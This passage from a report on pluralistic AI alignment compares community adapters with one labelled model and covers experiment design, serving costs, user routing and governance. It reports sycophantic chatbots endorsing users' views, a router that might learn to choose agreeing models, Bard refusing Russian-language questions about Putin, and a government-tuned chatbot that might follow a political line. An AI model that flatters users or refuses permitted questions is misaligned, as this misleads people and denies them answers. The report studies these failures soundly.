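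Neither design consistently performs better in these studies, and the differences are mostly small. None of the studies compares how well a single model with group labels and a set of adapters reproduce the disagreement within each group when both are trained on the same people's answers.

### A fair test

A researcher could run that test with existing methods by choosing perhaps 20 communities, freezing one base model and comparing four designs on the same data.

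| Design | Training data | How it identifies a community | How it handles a community left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | None | Label and a few sample answers in the input | The same way |
| One adapter without labels | All communities | It can't | Gives the average view |
| One adapter with labels | All communities | Label and a few sample answers in the input | Reads the new label and sample answers |
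| Separate adapters | One community each | The choice of adapter | Uses the adapter that best predicts the sample answers |

The first two designs are controls. The prompted model shows how much training adds, and the adapter without labels shows how much of that gain comes from information about the community. The main comparison is between the last two designs. For communities left out of training, both should receive the same sample answers so that neither has more information.

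**Adapter size.** If every adapter has rank 16, the 20 separate ones have 20 times as many weights in total as the single one, although both designs use the same number for each answer. The researcher should also train a single adapter of rank 320, which matches the total. If the separate adapters still do better, their advantage doesn't come only from having more weights.

Every design should train on each example the same number of times, and the researcher should put equal effort into tuning each design's training settings. Settings that suit 20 communities' data may undertrain an adapter that is trained on only a twentieth of it. Cross-entropy is a better objective for this comparison than preference optimisation, which exaggerates majorities in both designs and could hide a difference between them.

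The test should vary the amount of data, using, for example, 25, 100 and 400 people per community. The partial-pooling calculation suggests that sharing will help most with 25 people and matter little with 400. If one model learns the communities badly because they interfere with one another, the separate adapters should outperform it as the data grows.

To score the designs, the researcher should use questions from a different survey, with answers from people who weren't in the training data. The researcher should first adjust each design's temperature on separate questions, then measure the distances within communities and the gaps between them. Community members should judge written answers of similar length.

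**Number of questions.** Suppose the difference in distance between two designs varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about

(2.8 × 0.05 / 0.01)² = 196 questions

for each community. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the probability of detection. Related questions provide less information than independent ones, so the real number would be higher. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether the difference is larger than ordinary variation between runs.

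A further experiment would test the full modular system by comparing two sets of comments. The separate adapters would write one set, and the single labelled model would write the other, with a different community's label for each comment. The same main model would summarise each set. Only the source of the comments would differ, so the result would show whether separate weights improve the final answer or whether any trained model that writes several comments does equally well.

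### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues also tested two from 2025 on *VITAL*.

| Test on *VITAL* | Gemma 3 12B alone | Gemma 3 12B with community models | Qwen3 8B alone | Qwen3 8B with community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage | 32.4% | 19.7% | 23.0% | 25.6% |
| Steering to a value, accuracy | 72.5% | 46.2% | 57.1% | 40.4% |
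| Steering to a group, accuracy | 60.6% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 48.1% |
| Distance on moral dilemmas (lower is better) | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| Distance on polls (lower is better) | 0.386 | 0.275 | 0.349 | 0.287 |

The community models made steering worse by 14 to 26 percentage points, but they brought the answers closer to the target distributions every time. The older models showed the same pattern. Here too, a small model's comment may have replaced a better answer in the steering tests.

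Both of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. In the original *Modular Pluralism* tests, the community models raised value coverage for the largest Llama 2 model but not for the smallest. On *VITAL*, they lowered it for both.

A leading 2026 model would probably gain less from general arguments about vaccines or free speech, since it can produce those itself. Community data might still help with facts that are rare in its training text, such as how a small religious group is divided over organ donation. A fair test on a current model should therefore include communities that the model doesn't already represent well. It should also sample many answers when a commercial service hides the probabilities.

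## Counting the cost of each design

Most of the studies that trained both designs found only small differences in quality, so a developer may prefer the cheaper one. Twenty adapters swapped in and out of one base model cost little more to run than a single model. If 20 community models each write a comment before a main model answers, every answer costs many times as much as one from a single model. The figures below assume 20 communities and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

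### Data and training

Both designs need data from the same communities. If a developer pays 400 people in each of 20 communities $10 for half an hour, she spends $80,000 before recruitment and translation. A model that learns across communities might need fewer people. In the earlier partial-pooling example, pooled estimates from 25 people per community were as accurate as separate estimates from 50.

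Training costs much less. Suppose each community has 18,000 examples, about as many as PLURAL has per country, and each example is 500 tokens long. That makes 9 million tokens. With the base frozen, training takes about four operations per weight for each token: two to calculate the output and two to pass the error back through the layers. One community then needs

4 × 8 billion × 9 million ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

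An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it trains one adapter in about 38 minutes and 20 adapters in about 13 hours. Training a single adapter on all the communities' data also takes about 13 hours, because it processes as many tokens as the 20 adapters combined. At $2 per GPU-hour, either design costs about $26 to train. DPO costs more because it processes two answers per example and compares the model with its starting point. Even if the developer repeated the training 50 times to find good settings, she would still spend far less on training than on the data.

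### Memory for 20 communities

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the base model takes about 16 GB and 20 complete copies take 320 GB. The copies would fill four 80 GB GPUs and leave no memory for answering requests.

Adapters are much smaller. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a rank-16 adapter has 16(m + n) weights. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with seven such matrices:

- The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and need 131,072 adapter weights each.
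- The key and value matrices are 4,096 by 1,024 and need 81,920 each.
- The three feed-forward matrices have sides of 4,096 and 14,336 and need 294,912 each.

Each adapter has 1.31 million weights per layer and about 42 million in total, which take up 84 MB. Twenty adapters take about 1.7 GB, so the whole system needs less than 18 GB for its weights. A single adapter for all 20 communities takes 84 MB at the same rank, or 1.7 GB at rank 320, the size suggested earlier for a fair comparison.

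Conversations can take more memory than the adapters. The model stores two vectors per layer for every token it has read or written, so it doesn't have to process the text again. In Llama 3 8B, this store, called the KV cache, takes 32 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 values × 2 bytes, or about 131 KB, per token. One adapter therefore takes as much memory as 640 tokens of conversation. If 32 people each have a 4,000-token conversation at the same time, their caches take almost 17 GB, ten times as much as all 20 adapters.

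### Serving many adapters at once

A GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory to produce one token. Reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the GPU can process many requests together, which is called batching, in almost the same time as one. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that with short texts, a step that adds one token to every request in the batch took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 milliseconds for 32.

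Batching works only when the requests use the same weights. A developer can merge an adapter into the base, which adds no work per token, but a request for the Indian adapter then can't share a batch with one for the Brazilian adapter. The alternative is to keep the adapter separate and use the identity

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB.

The GPU calculates xW for all the requests together, then adds the small term xAB for each request's own adapter. In the worked example, an adapter adds about 42 million weights to the model's 8 billion, which increases the arithmetic by about half a per cent.

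*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 GPU. It also tested a standard library that loads one adapter, answers its requests and then switches to the next. The table gives requests answered per second.

| Number of adapters | Shared base, separate adapters | Merged copies of the model | One adapter at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
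| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 reduced the speed by only about 5 per cent. The system keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. A batch holds a limited number of requests, so the number of adapters in use stops growing even as the collection grows. The library in the last column also lacks other optimisations, so switching accounts for only part of its slowness.

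Merging can still make sense with very few communities. On a 13-billion-parameter model with two adapters, merged copies handled 3.83 requests per second, compared with 4.49 for the shared base. Sheng and colleagues merged adapters into a single copy and switched between them. This was faster than calculating adapters separately when there was one adapter, but slower when there were more than two, because the GPU was partly idle during each switch.

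Sheng and colleagues used small adapters of rank 8 for the results in the table. Chen and colleagues used rank 16 on all the matrices, as in the worked example. Their system generated 1,044 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the speed was about the same whether every request used a different adapter or all used the same one. A leading serving system generated 1,140 tokens per second running the base model without adapters. A single pluralistic model with its adapter merged in would run at the base model's speed, so by this measure separate adapters reduce output by about 8 per cent. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 12 per cent.

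Switching adapters adds little delay if the software is built for it. Chen and colleagues needed about 2 milliseconds to copy an adapter to the GPU, while a typical step of text generation took about 30. The GPU can continue with other requests during the copying. Twenty adapters are small enough to stay on the GPU permanently, which removes this delay. Changing adapters mid-conversation takes longer because the KV cache was computed with the old adapter, so the system would normally have to process the conversation again with the new one.

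Real traffic is uneven, and a small community may send few requests. Sheng and colleagues ran a test with logs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, treating each of about 26 models in the logs as an adapter. They found a pattern similar to that in their artificial tests. They also describe grouping requests for the same adapter to increase output, but warn that this can be unfair to some adapters. In a pluralistic system, the smallest communities might wait longest, so a developer should measure delay for each community as well as on average.

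Newer systems reduce the overhead further. Shah and Wagle keep the most used adapters ready in GPU memory, which lets the GPU replay a prepared sequence of operations. They report that this cut the 99th-percentile delay by a factor of 67. *Compress then Serve* (2024) compresses 500 adapters together. A system with 20 adapters doesn't need this, and compressing them together might blur the small differences between communities.

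### Longer prompts

A short label such as "The user is from Brazil" adds almost nothing to the compute or memory a single model needs, but a 1,000-token page of survey results takes 131 MB of KV cache, more than an adapter does. If everyone in a community gets the same description, the system can process it once and reuse the result. Storing these results for 20 communities takes 2.6 GB.

When the description contains a user's own sample answers, the system can't share it across users. Reading a 1,000-token description takes more than three times as much arithmetic as writing a 300-token answer. The difference in time is smaller because a GPU can process the whole prompt at once but must write the answer token by token. Long texts also reduce the benefit of batching. In Chen and colleagues' tests with longer texts, a step for 32 requests took 34 milliseconds instead of 13. A developer who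 relies on long descriptions may save money by training the model to respond to short labels.

### When community models write comments

With switchable adapters, only one model answers each request. In *Modular Pluralism*, six community models write comments, and the main model then reads them. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the model's size and the number of tokens.

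Suppose the main model has 70 billion parameters, and six community models with 7 billion parameters each write a comment as long as the final answer. To write one token each, the community models use 6 × 7 = 42 billion parameters in total, compared with the main model's 70 billion. Writing the comments therefore adds 60 per cent to the computation needed to write the answer.

*Modular Pluralism* makes the same calculation for GPT-4. Because GPT-4's size was unknown, the paper uses the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3 model instead, and finds that the comments add 42/405, or 10.4 per cent. It concludes that community models add little computation to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

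This leaves out the arithmetic needed to read the comments. The main model has to process six comments with all its own weights, which takes six times as much arithmetic as writing one answer as long as a single comment. This share of the total doesn't shrink as the main model grows, unlike the share needed to write the comments.

| Main model | Extra arithmetic to write six comments | Extra arithmetic to read them | Total compared with the main model alone |
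|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 600% | 600% | 13 times |
| 13 billion | 323% | 600% | 10.2 times |
| 70 billion | 60% | 600% | 7.6 times |
| 405 billion | 10.4% | 600% | 7.1 times |

These totals exaggerate the difference in price, since reading is faster than writing. If a commercial provider charges a fifth as much for tokens read as for tokens written, reading the comments adds 120 per cent to the price of the answer, which is still far more than 10.4 per cent. The saving from a large main model may also be smaller than its total size suggests. If the main model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 40 billion weights for each token, writing the comments adds 105 per cent.

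The researchers also estimate that steering adds only 1.7 per cent, because the system uses only the most suitable community model. But in the method they describe, all six models write comments before the main model chooses one. The 1.7 per cent would apply to a router that chose a community model based on that model's description, again without counting the computation needed to read its comment.

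In distributional mode, the main model reads the question six times, once with each comment. If the question has 100 tokens and each comment has 200, the main model reads 1,800 tokens instead of 100. A researcher who runs a survey once may accept this, since even 1,800 tokens take little compute to read. However, 10.4 per cent is a poor estimate of the increase.

The amount of computation also rises with the number of communities. With 20 community models of 8 billion parameters each and a 70-billion-parameter main model, writing the comments adds 229 per cent and reading them adds 2,000 per cent. A developer could limit this by asking for shorter comments or by consulting only a few communities for each question, though consulting fewer risks leaving out a relevant one.

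### Waiting for an answer

The main model can't start summarising the comments until the community models have finished writing them. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 200-token comment takes 6 seconds, and a 512-token comment, the limit in *Modular Pluralism*, takes about 15. The community models can run at the same time, and because they are adapters on one base model, a single GPU can generate all six comments in one batch. The user still waits those seconds before seeing any text, whereas a single model can start displaying its answer almost immediately.

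Zheng and colleagues measured a longer delay for VISPA, which steers one model to write six comments from different values. Choosing the values took 6.6 seconds, and writing the comments took 37 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model or 46 seconds with Llama 3 8B. These times exclude the main model's own answer. They used V100 GPUs, which are older than the A100. They also used a general-purpose library that was slow in Chen and colleagues' tests, so better software would probably shorten the delay.

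### Changes after release

*Modular Pluralism* says it is very expensive to retrain a model after discovering that it represents a group badly, but the paper doesn't measure the cost. Retraining all the weights of a leading commercial model would certainly be expensive, but retraining one adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost much less. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier training example.

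| Change | Training time, one labelled adapter | Training time, separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Add a 21st community | 13.4 hours | 38 minutes |
| Correct one community's data | 12.8 hours | 38 minutes |
| Withdraw one community | 12.2 hours | None |
| Move to a new base of the same size | 12.8 hours | 12.8 hours |

Separate adapters are quicker to update, but even the longest run in the table costs less than $30. The single model's developer could also avoid starting again by continuing to train it on the new community's data mixed with a tenth of the old examples, which would take about two hours. The old examples help stop the model from forgetting the other communities, but she would have to test whether this had worked.

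Interference is a greater concern than the price of training. Correcting the data for one community can change the answers for the other 19 if they all share a single adapter, but not if each has its own. Such changes matter most to a community that has already reviewed and approved its model.

Adding a community also affects the rest of the system. Shah and Wagle argue that a developer can add a skill by training and loading a new adapter, without retraining the existing ones. But their router has one output for each adapter, so it would need a new output and some training to use it, unlike a router that reads descriptions. In a system that averages the communities' answers, the developer must also change the weights in the average.

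Withdrawing a community can be as simple as deleting its adapter. The developer of a single model can block a community's label at once, but what the model learned from that community's data stays in the weights until she retrains it. Separate adapters have the same problem if they all started from one adapter trained on everybody's data, the approach suggested earlier to help small communities. Removing one community's influence would then mean retraining the shared adapter and every adapter built on it.

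Changing the base model removes most of the upkeep advantage, since an adapter may work badly on any version other than the one it was trained on. Developers should record the exact version of the base model with each adapter. *Modular Pluralism* names version 0.2 of the Mistral model in its main text but version 0.1 in its implementation details, so anyone who rebuilds the system has to find out which one was used.

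Community models that write comments are easier to maintain when the main model changes, because the developer does not have to retrain them. This is useful when a commercial provider withdraws an old model, although the new one may summarise the comments differently.

### Repeating the safety tests

Every adapter can change how the model handles harmful requests, so each needs its own safety test. PLURAL's training data, for example, includes replies that defend bribery. A single model also needs testing with each label, because it may behave safely with one and unsafely with another. Either design needs at least 20 sets of tests at first.

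A GPU running at Chen and colleagues' speed finishes an automated test of 2,000 requests with 300-token answers in about 10 minutes. Human review takes much longer. If reviewers check 100 answers for each community and spend two minutes on each answer, 20 communities take 67 hours. After one community's data changes, a developer with separate adapters has to repeat about 3 hours of this review, while a developer with a single model may have to repeat all 67 because any of the other communities' answers could have changed.

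Reviewing every pair of the 20 adapters would take another 633 hours, because there are 190 pairs. Changing one adapter affects 19 of them. A single model that accepts two labels at once has just as many pairs, and retraining it could affect them all. A system that allows any combination of the 20 has more than a million combinations, so the developer has to restrict them or test only a sample.

When a main model summarises all the comments, adding a new community model can change any answer, even if the other community models stay the same. The developer then has to test the whole system again, including whether a harmful comment from one community model can reach the final answer.

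## Deciding whose values apply and where to set limits

In most of the tests described so far, the researcher tells the model whose view to give. A chatbot in everyday use seldom gets that information, so the developer has to decide how to match people with communities, who may speak for a community, and which of its values the system should refuse to promote. Higher accuracy scores don't settle any of this. LaCroix treats such decisions as matters of governance, in which people have to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this.

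### Matching people with communities

A system can let users choose a community or try to work out where they belong. Each method goes wrong in its own way.

| How the system decides | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The user picks a community | The list lacks the right option, or the choice goes out of date | Ask users later whether the answers represented them |
| It infers an identity from the wording | It mistakes a dialect, name or topic for membership | Compare its guesses with what consenting users say about themselves |
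| It uses location or language | It treats migrants, visitors and minorities as typical residents | Ask the same question from several places and in several languages |
| It uses past conversations | It mistakes research, or a question asked for a relative, for the user's own view | Repeat the request without the history and compare the answers |

The second check should cover each community separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when results for small groups are very poor. Suppose a community makes up 2 per cent of 10,000 users, and the system correctly classifies 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of everyone else. It identifies 180 of the 200 members but also assigns 980 outsiders to the community, so about 84 per cent of the people who get that community's answers don't belong to it.

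The language of a question can affect whether a model answers at all, as well as the values in its answer. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's Bard chatbot declined questions about Putin in Russian but answered them in English. This affected people asking in Russian wherever they lived and whatever they thought of Putin.

When a request doesn't give enough information, the system can ask a question instead of guessing. Current models may not do this reliably. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, gave four models 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses recognised the problem and handled it well, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. The researchers present this as a small demonstration, so it doesn't show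 how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

All the methods in the table also create privacy risks. Agarwal and colleagues could usually predict a person's country from her survey answers alone. A long history of questions about family and work might therefore reveal where a user comes from, and perhaps her religion or politics too. If a router logs which community model answered each user, the log sorts people by belief, which could be dangerous in a country that punishes a faith or a sexuality. A developer could reduce the risk by storing each user's community label on the user's device and keeping only totals on its own servers. An outside auditor could test this by trying to predict users' religion or politics from the data the developer still holds.

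### When the label is right and the answer is wrong

People often disagree with their own group. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. At least two people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3 per cent of cases.

The researchers also measured agreement within groups on whether an answer was toxic. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

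α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters. Knowing someone's group therefore gives only a weak indication of how she will judge a particular answer.

In the earlier 60/40 example, if the system gives each user the most common answer in her community, 14 per cent of users get an answer they wouldn't have chosen, even when everyone is assigned to the right community. These users are in their community's minority. If the system puts one person in ten in the wrong community, the figure rises to 21 per cent. Assigning everyone correctly would therefore remove only a third of the errors.

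Accurate models of two groups may also fail to show what people who belong to both would choose. Suppose a population is divided equally among young religious, young secular, older religious and older secular people. Among the young religious and the older secular, 80 per cent of each group choose A, but only 40 per cent of each of the other two groups do. The average is then 60 per cent among young people, among religious people and overall. A developer with one accurate model of young people and another of religious people could not work out from these averages that 80 per cent of young religious people choose A.

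A developer can't build a model for every combination of traits. Five traits with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, so a national survey of 1,200 people would average about one respondent per combination. *Modular Pluralism* lists these intersecting communities among the method's unsolved challenges. The developer can at least check for poor results by scoring answers for each combination that has enough people, as well as for each trait.

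Agarwal and colleagues note that a model risks stereotyping users if it treats them all as holding the typical views of their country, but hides real differences between countries if it ignores national tendencies. They don't say which default is right. Their human evaluators judged which answer was more typical of the country, not which one they agreed with. A developer could ask members of a community both questions. If they call an answer typical but say it doesn't represent them, the model may have learned a stereotype.

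### The same decision inside a prompt

A single model conditioned on a group also requires assigning each user to a group. If its input wrongly includes "The user is from Brazil", the model reflects the wrong group's values, just as a system with community adapters would if it chose the wrong adapter.

Routers make such mistakes easier to find. A developer can see which community model the router chose, count how often it chooses each one and let the user correct it. If she puts a user's whole history into a single model's prompt, the model may shift towards one group's views without naming the group. She can get much of the router's transparency by having a separate step choose a group label, show it to the user and then add it to the prompt. She can also test for hidden assignments by changing one personal detail in the history, such as the name of a church, and checking whether the advice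 changes.

A label's influence can also fade. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots drift significantly from the persona in their prompt within about eight turns of conversation. An adapter stays active throughout, but the model's answers might drift too as the conversation grows. Evaluators could check either design for drift by asking the same question on the first and tenth turns.

### Seeing only agreeable views

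Even a system that assigns people correctly can do harm by telling them only what they already believe. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which overly agreeable chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 per cent more often than human judges of the same situations. The chatbots made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with another person, yet users trusted these chatbots more and rated them more highly.

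This evidence concerns agreeable chatbots in general, not community models. But a router trained on user ratings could learn to pick whichever community model agrees with the user. Steering a model towards a group could have a similar effect, since ordinary models already cover fewer opposing views once a user reveals a belief.

User satisfaction can't reveal this failure, because people like answers that agree with them. A better check is to send the same question from two invented users with opposite beliefs and count the views each answer covers. Researchers could also ask real users, after several weeks, to explain the other side's best argument.

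Overton answers avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on who is asking. Ghosh and colleagues propose interfaces that show several personas at once, so a resident who asks about car-free streets would see a shopkeeper's reply beside a cyclist's. They note that most research on pluralistic AI relies on automated scores or expert ratings, so there is little evidence about how these displays affect the people who use them.

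### Who speaks for a community

A developer, an outside institution or the community's members could control a community model. One reason to give members control is that they are the most likely to notice when the model misrepresents them. Another is that it would give them the power to correct the model. LaCroix points out that the communities most affected by predictive policing models are the least able to correct them.

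LaCroix analyses alignment as a principal–agent problem, a concept from economics in which one party acts for another who can't fully observe its actions. A community would face this problem if it supplied the training text but couldn't inspect the finished model. To have real control, it would therefore need the right to test the model, demand corrections and withdraw it.

A community that supplies the ratings but lets the developer decide how to handle disagreement among raters may achieve little. In the US and German experiment, the researchers trained models on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the models' answers were. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on every individual rating lowered it by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. The choice of how to handle disagreement therefore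 made more than twice as much difference as the choice between women's and men's ratings.

The choice of judge also matters. The same researchers found that training on white or liberal raters' feedback produced more emotionally aware answers than training on Black or conservative raters' feedback. GPT-4o-mini also scored these answers. Its scores mostly agreed with human experts' scores, but they don't show which answers Black or conservative users would have found more emotionally aware.

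Under community control, the most active members may speak for everyone. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and 50 of them write 60 per cent of the posts. If 80 per cent of those 50 people favour A but only 40 per cent of the other members do, then 42 per cent of all members favour A. If people post in line with their views, however, 64 per cent of the posts favour it. A model trained on the posts would present A as the majority view, although most members do not favour it. *Modular Pluralism* warns that a badly designed set of community models could reinforce stereotypes in a similar way. Surveying a random sample of members, including those who never post, would reveal any gap between the posts and the members' views.

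An institution can collect better data than a forum, but it may have its own interests. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was fine-tuning ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government. G42, the company in talks with OpenAI, is an AI conglomerate whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. The new version would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. An unnamed person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

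A government's version of ChatGPT would represent the government, whose views may differ from those of the people it governs. Researchers could check for such differences by comparing the chatbot's answers with the ordinary ChatGPT's and with an anonymous survey of residents. The survey would have to protect people who disagree with the government, or they might hide their opinions from the researchers too.

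### Values that a system should not promote

Representing a community faithfully can mean expressing views that a developer considers harmful. Training PLURAL's country adapters hardly changed their scores on gender egalitarianism, which may be because the new training conflicted with existing safety training. Agarwal and colleagues call this one plausible explanation but don't test it. Scores on humane orientation got worse after training, which a conflict over gender doesn't explain, so there may be other causes. Researchers could test the explanation by training the same adapters on a version of the base model that hasn't had safety training. It would be more convincing if scores on gender egalitarianism then changed as much as scores on the other dimensions. Researchers should also count the training examples that concern gender, since having too few could produce the same result.

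Even if the explanation is right, someone still has to decide whether the resistance is a fault or a useful safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women would be faithful representation or the reproduction of harmful bias, and leave the decision to others. The answer may depend partly on the task. Developers could allow a model to tell a researcher how many people in a country think men should have priority for jobs, since that is reporting a fact, but forbid it from advising an employer to reject women, since that would help put the opinion into practice.

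*Modular Pluralism* also warns that hateful fringe communities might seek better representation, and that someone could train a community model on hateful posts. The paper asks anyone who uses the system to make sure that its community models were not engineered for malicious purposes. But ordinary training on a hateful forum could produce a hateful model even if nobody meant it to, so the developer also has to test what the model writes.

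Bao and colleagues take a broader view of who should have a say. They count a group as a legitimate stakeholder if, among other things, the system's decisions materially affect the group's welfare or rights. By that standard, the people a hateful community attacks have a stake in its model even though they aren't members, and women have a stake in any model that gives advice about hiring them.

Bao and colleagues would also apply firm limits on safety, law and privacy before trying to satisfy different values. The order matters because a single combined score can hide a serious violation. Suppose a developer gives each answer one rating from 0 to 10 for fit with a community and another for safety, then adds them. An answer with 10 for fit and 2 for safety beats one with 5 for fit and 6 for safety, by 12 to 11. If the developer first rejects every answer that scores below 5 for safety, the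 second answer wins.

### Where to put the limits

A developer can build limits into the shared base model, each community model or the main model that writes the final answer.

| Where the limit applies | Advantage | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | One round of safety training covers every community | Adapter training may weaken it, or it may block lawful minority views | Run the same harmful requests and lawful opinions with every adapter or label |
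| Each community model | A community can add rules of its own | A careless or malicious builder can leave the limits out | Have someone other than the builder test the model |
| Main model | It also covers community models that outsiders trained | It may repeat a harmful comment or drop a lawful one | Insert harmful comments and merely unpopular ones, and count how many reach the answer |

Limits can be set in several of these places at once. The developer could build a few common limits into the base model and check the final answer against them, while each community adds stricter rules for its own model. A religious community, for example, could add a rule against jokes about its faith, but it couldn't remove the common rule against encouraging violence.

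Limits in the main model are hard to inspect because the model already leaves out about half the comments it receives. If a community's objection is missing from the final answer, a safety rule may have removed it, or the main model may have left it out of the summary. The developer can tell which happened only if the system records each comment it blocks and why. A system that switches between adapters has no main model to review the answer, so it needs a separate filter for any limit at that stage.

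### What OpenAI lets others change

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's published rules for model behavior into hard rules and defaults. Neither users nor businesses that build on the models can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid help with serious harm or lawbreaking. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. The model may adjust its tone or style to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only after an explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want its factual stance to drift without the user noticing.

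Under this policy, a model could become more formal to match a user's writing, but it shouldn't guess her politics and present the facts from that side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation and localisation can override only the lowest level of rules, called guidelines, unless the law requires more.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies the policy to national versions, including a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula. Localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If OpenAI has to leave something out by law, it must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also wants its models to reflect local norms and values, which aren't always clearly separate from the balance of facts. For example, the medical risks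 of an abortion are facts, but putting them first in an answer may also express a view about abortion.

OpenAI promises to be objective and to tell users when something has been omitted, but only in products it provides directly to consumers. These promises may not cover a version built for a government, as in the UAE project. OpenAI's bans on mass surveillance, persecution and manipulation apply everywhere, but a chatbot could follow a government's political line without clearly breaking any of them. Researchers could check for omissions by asking the local and global versions the same questions and noting what the local version leaves out without saying so.

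OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow all its published rules, and has released test scenarios to measure how well they do. These tests don't measure whether the rules are fair to a particular community. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the rules and the company collects public feedback, but only its staff can approve the final version.
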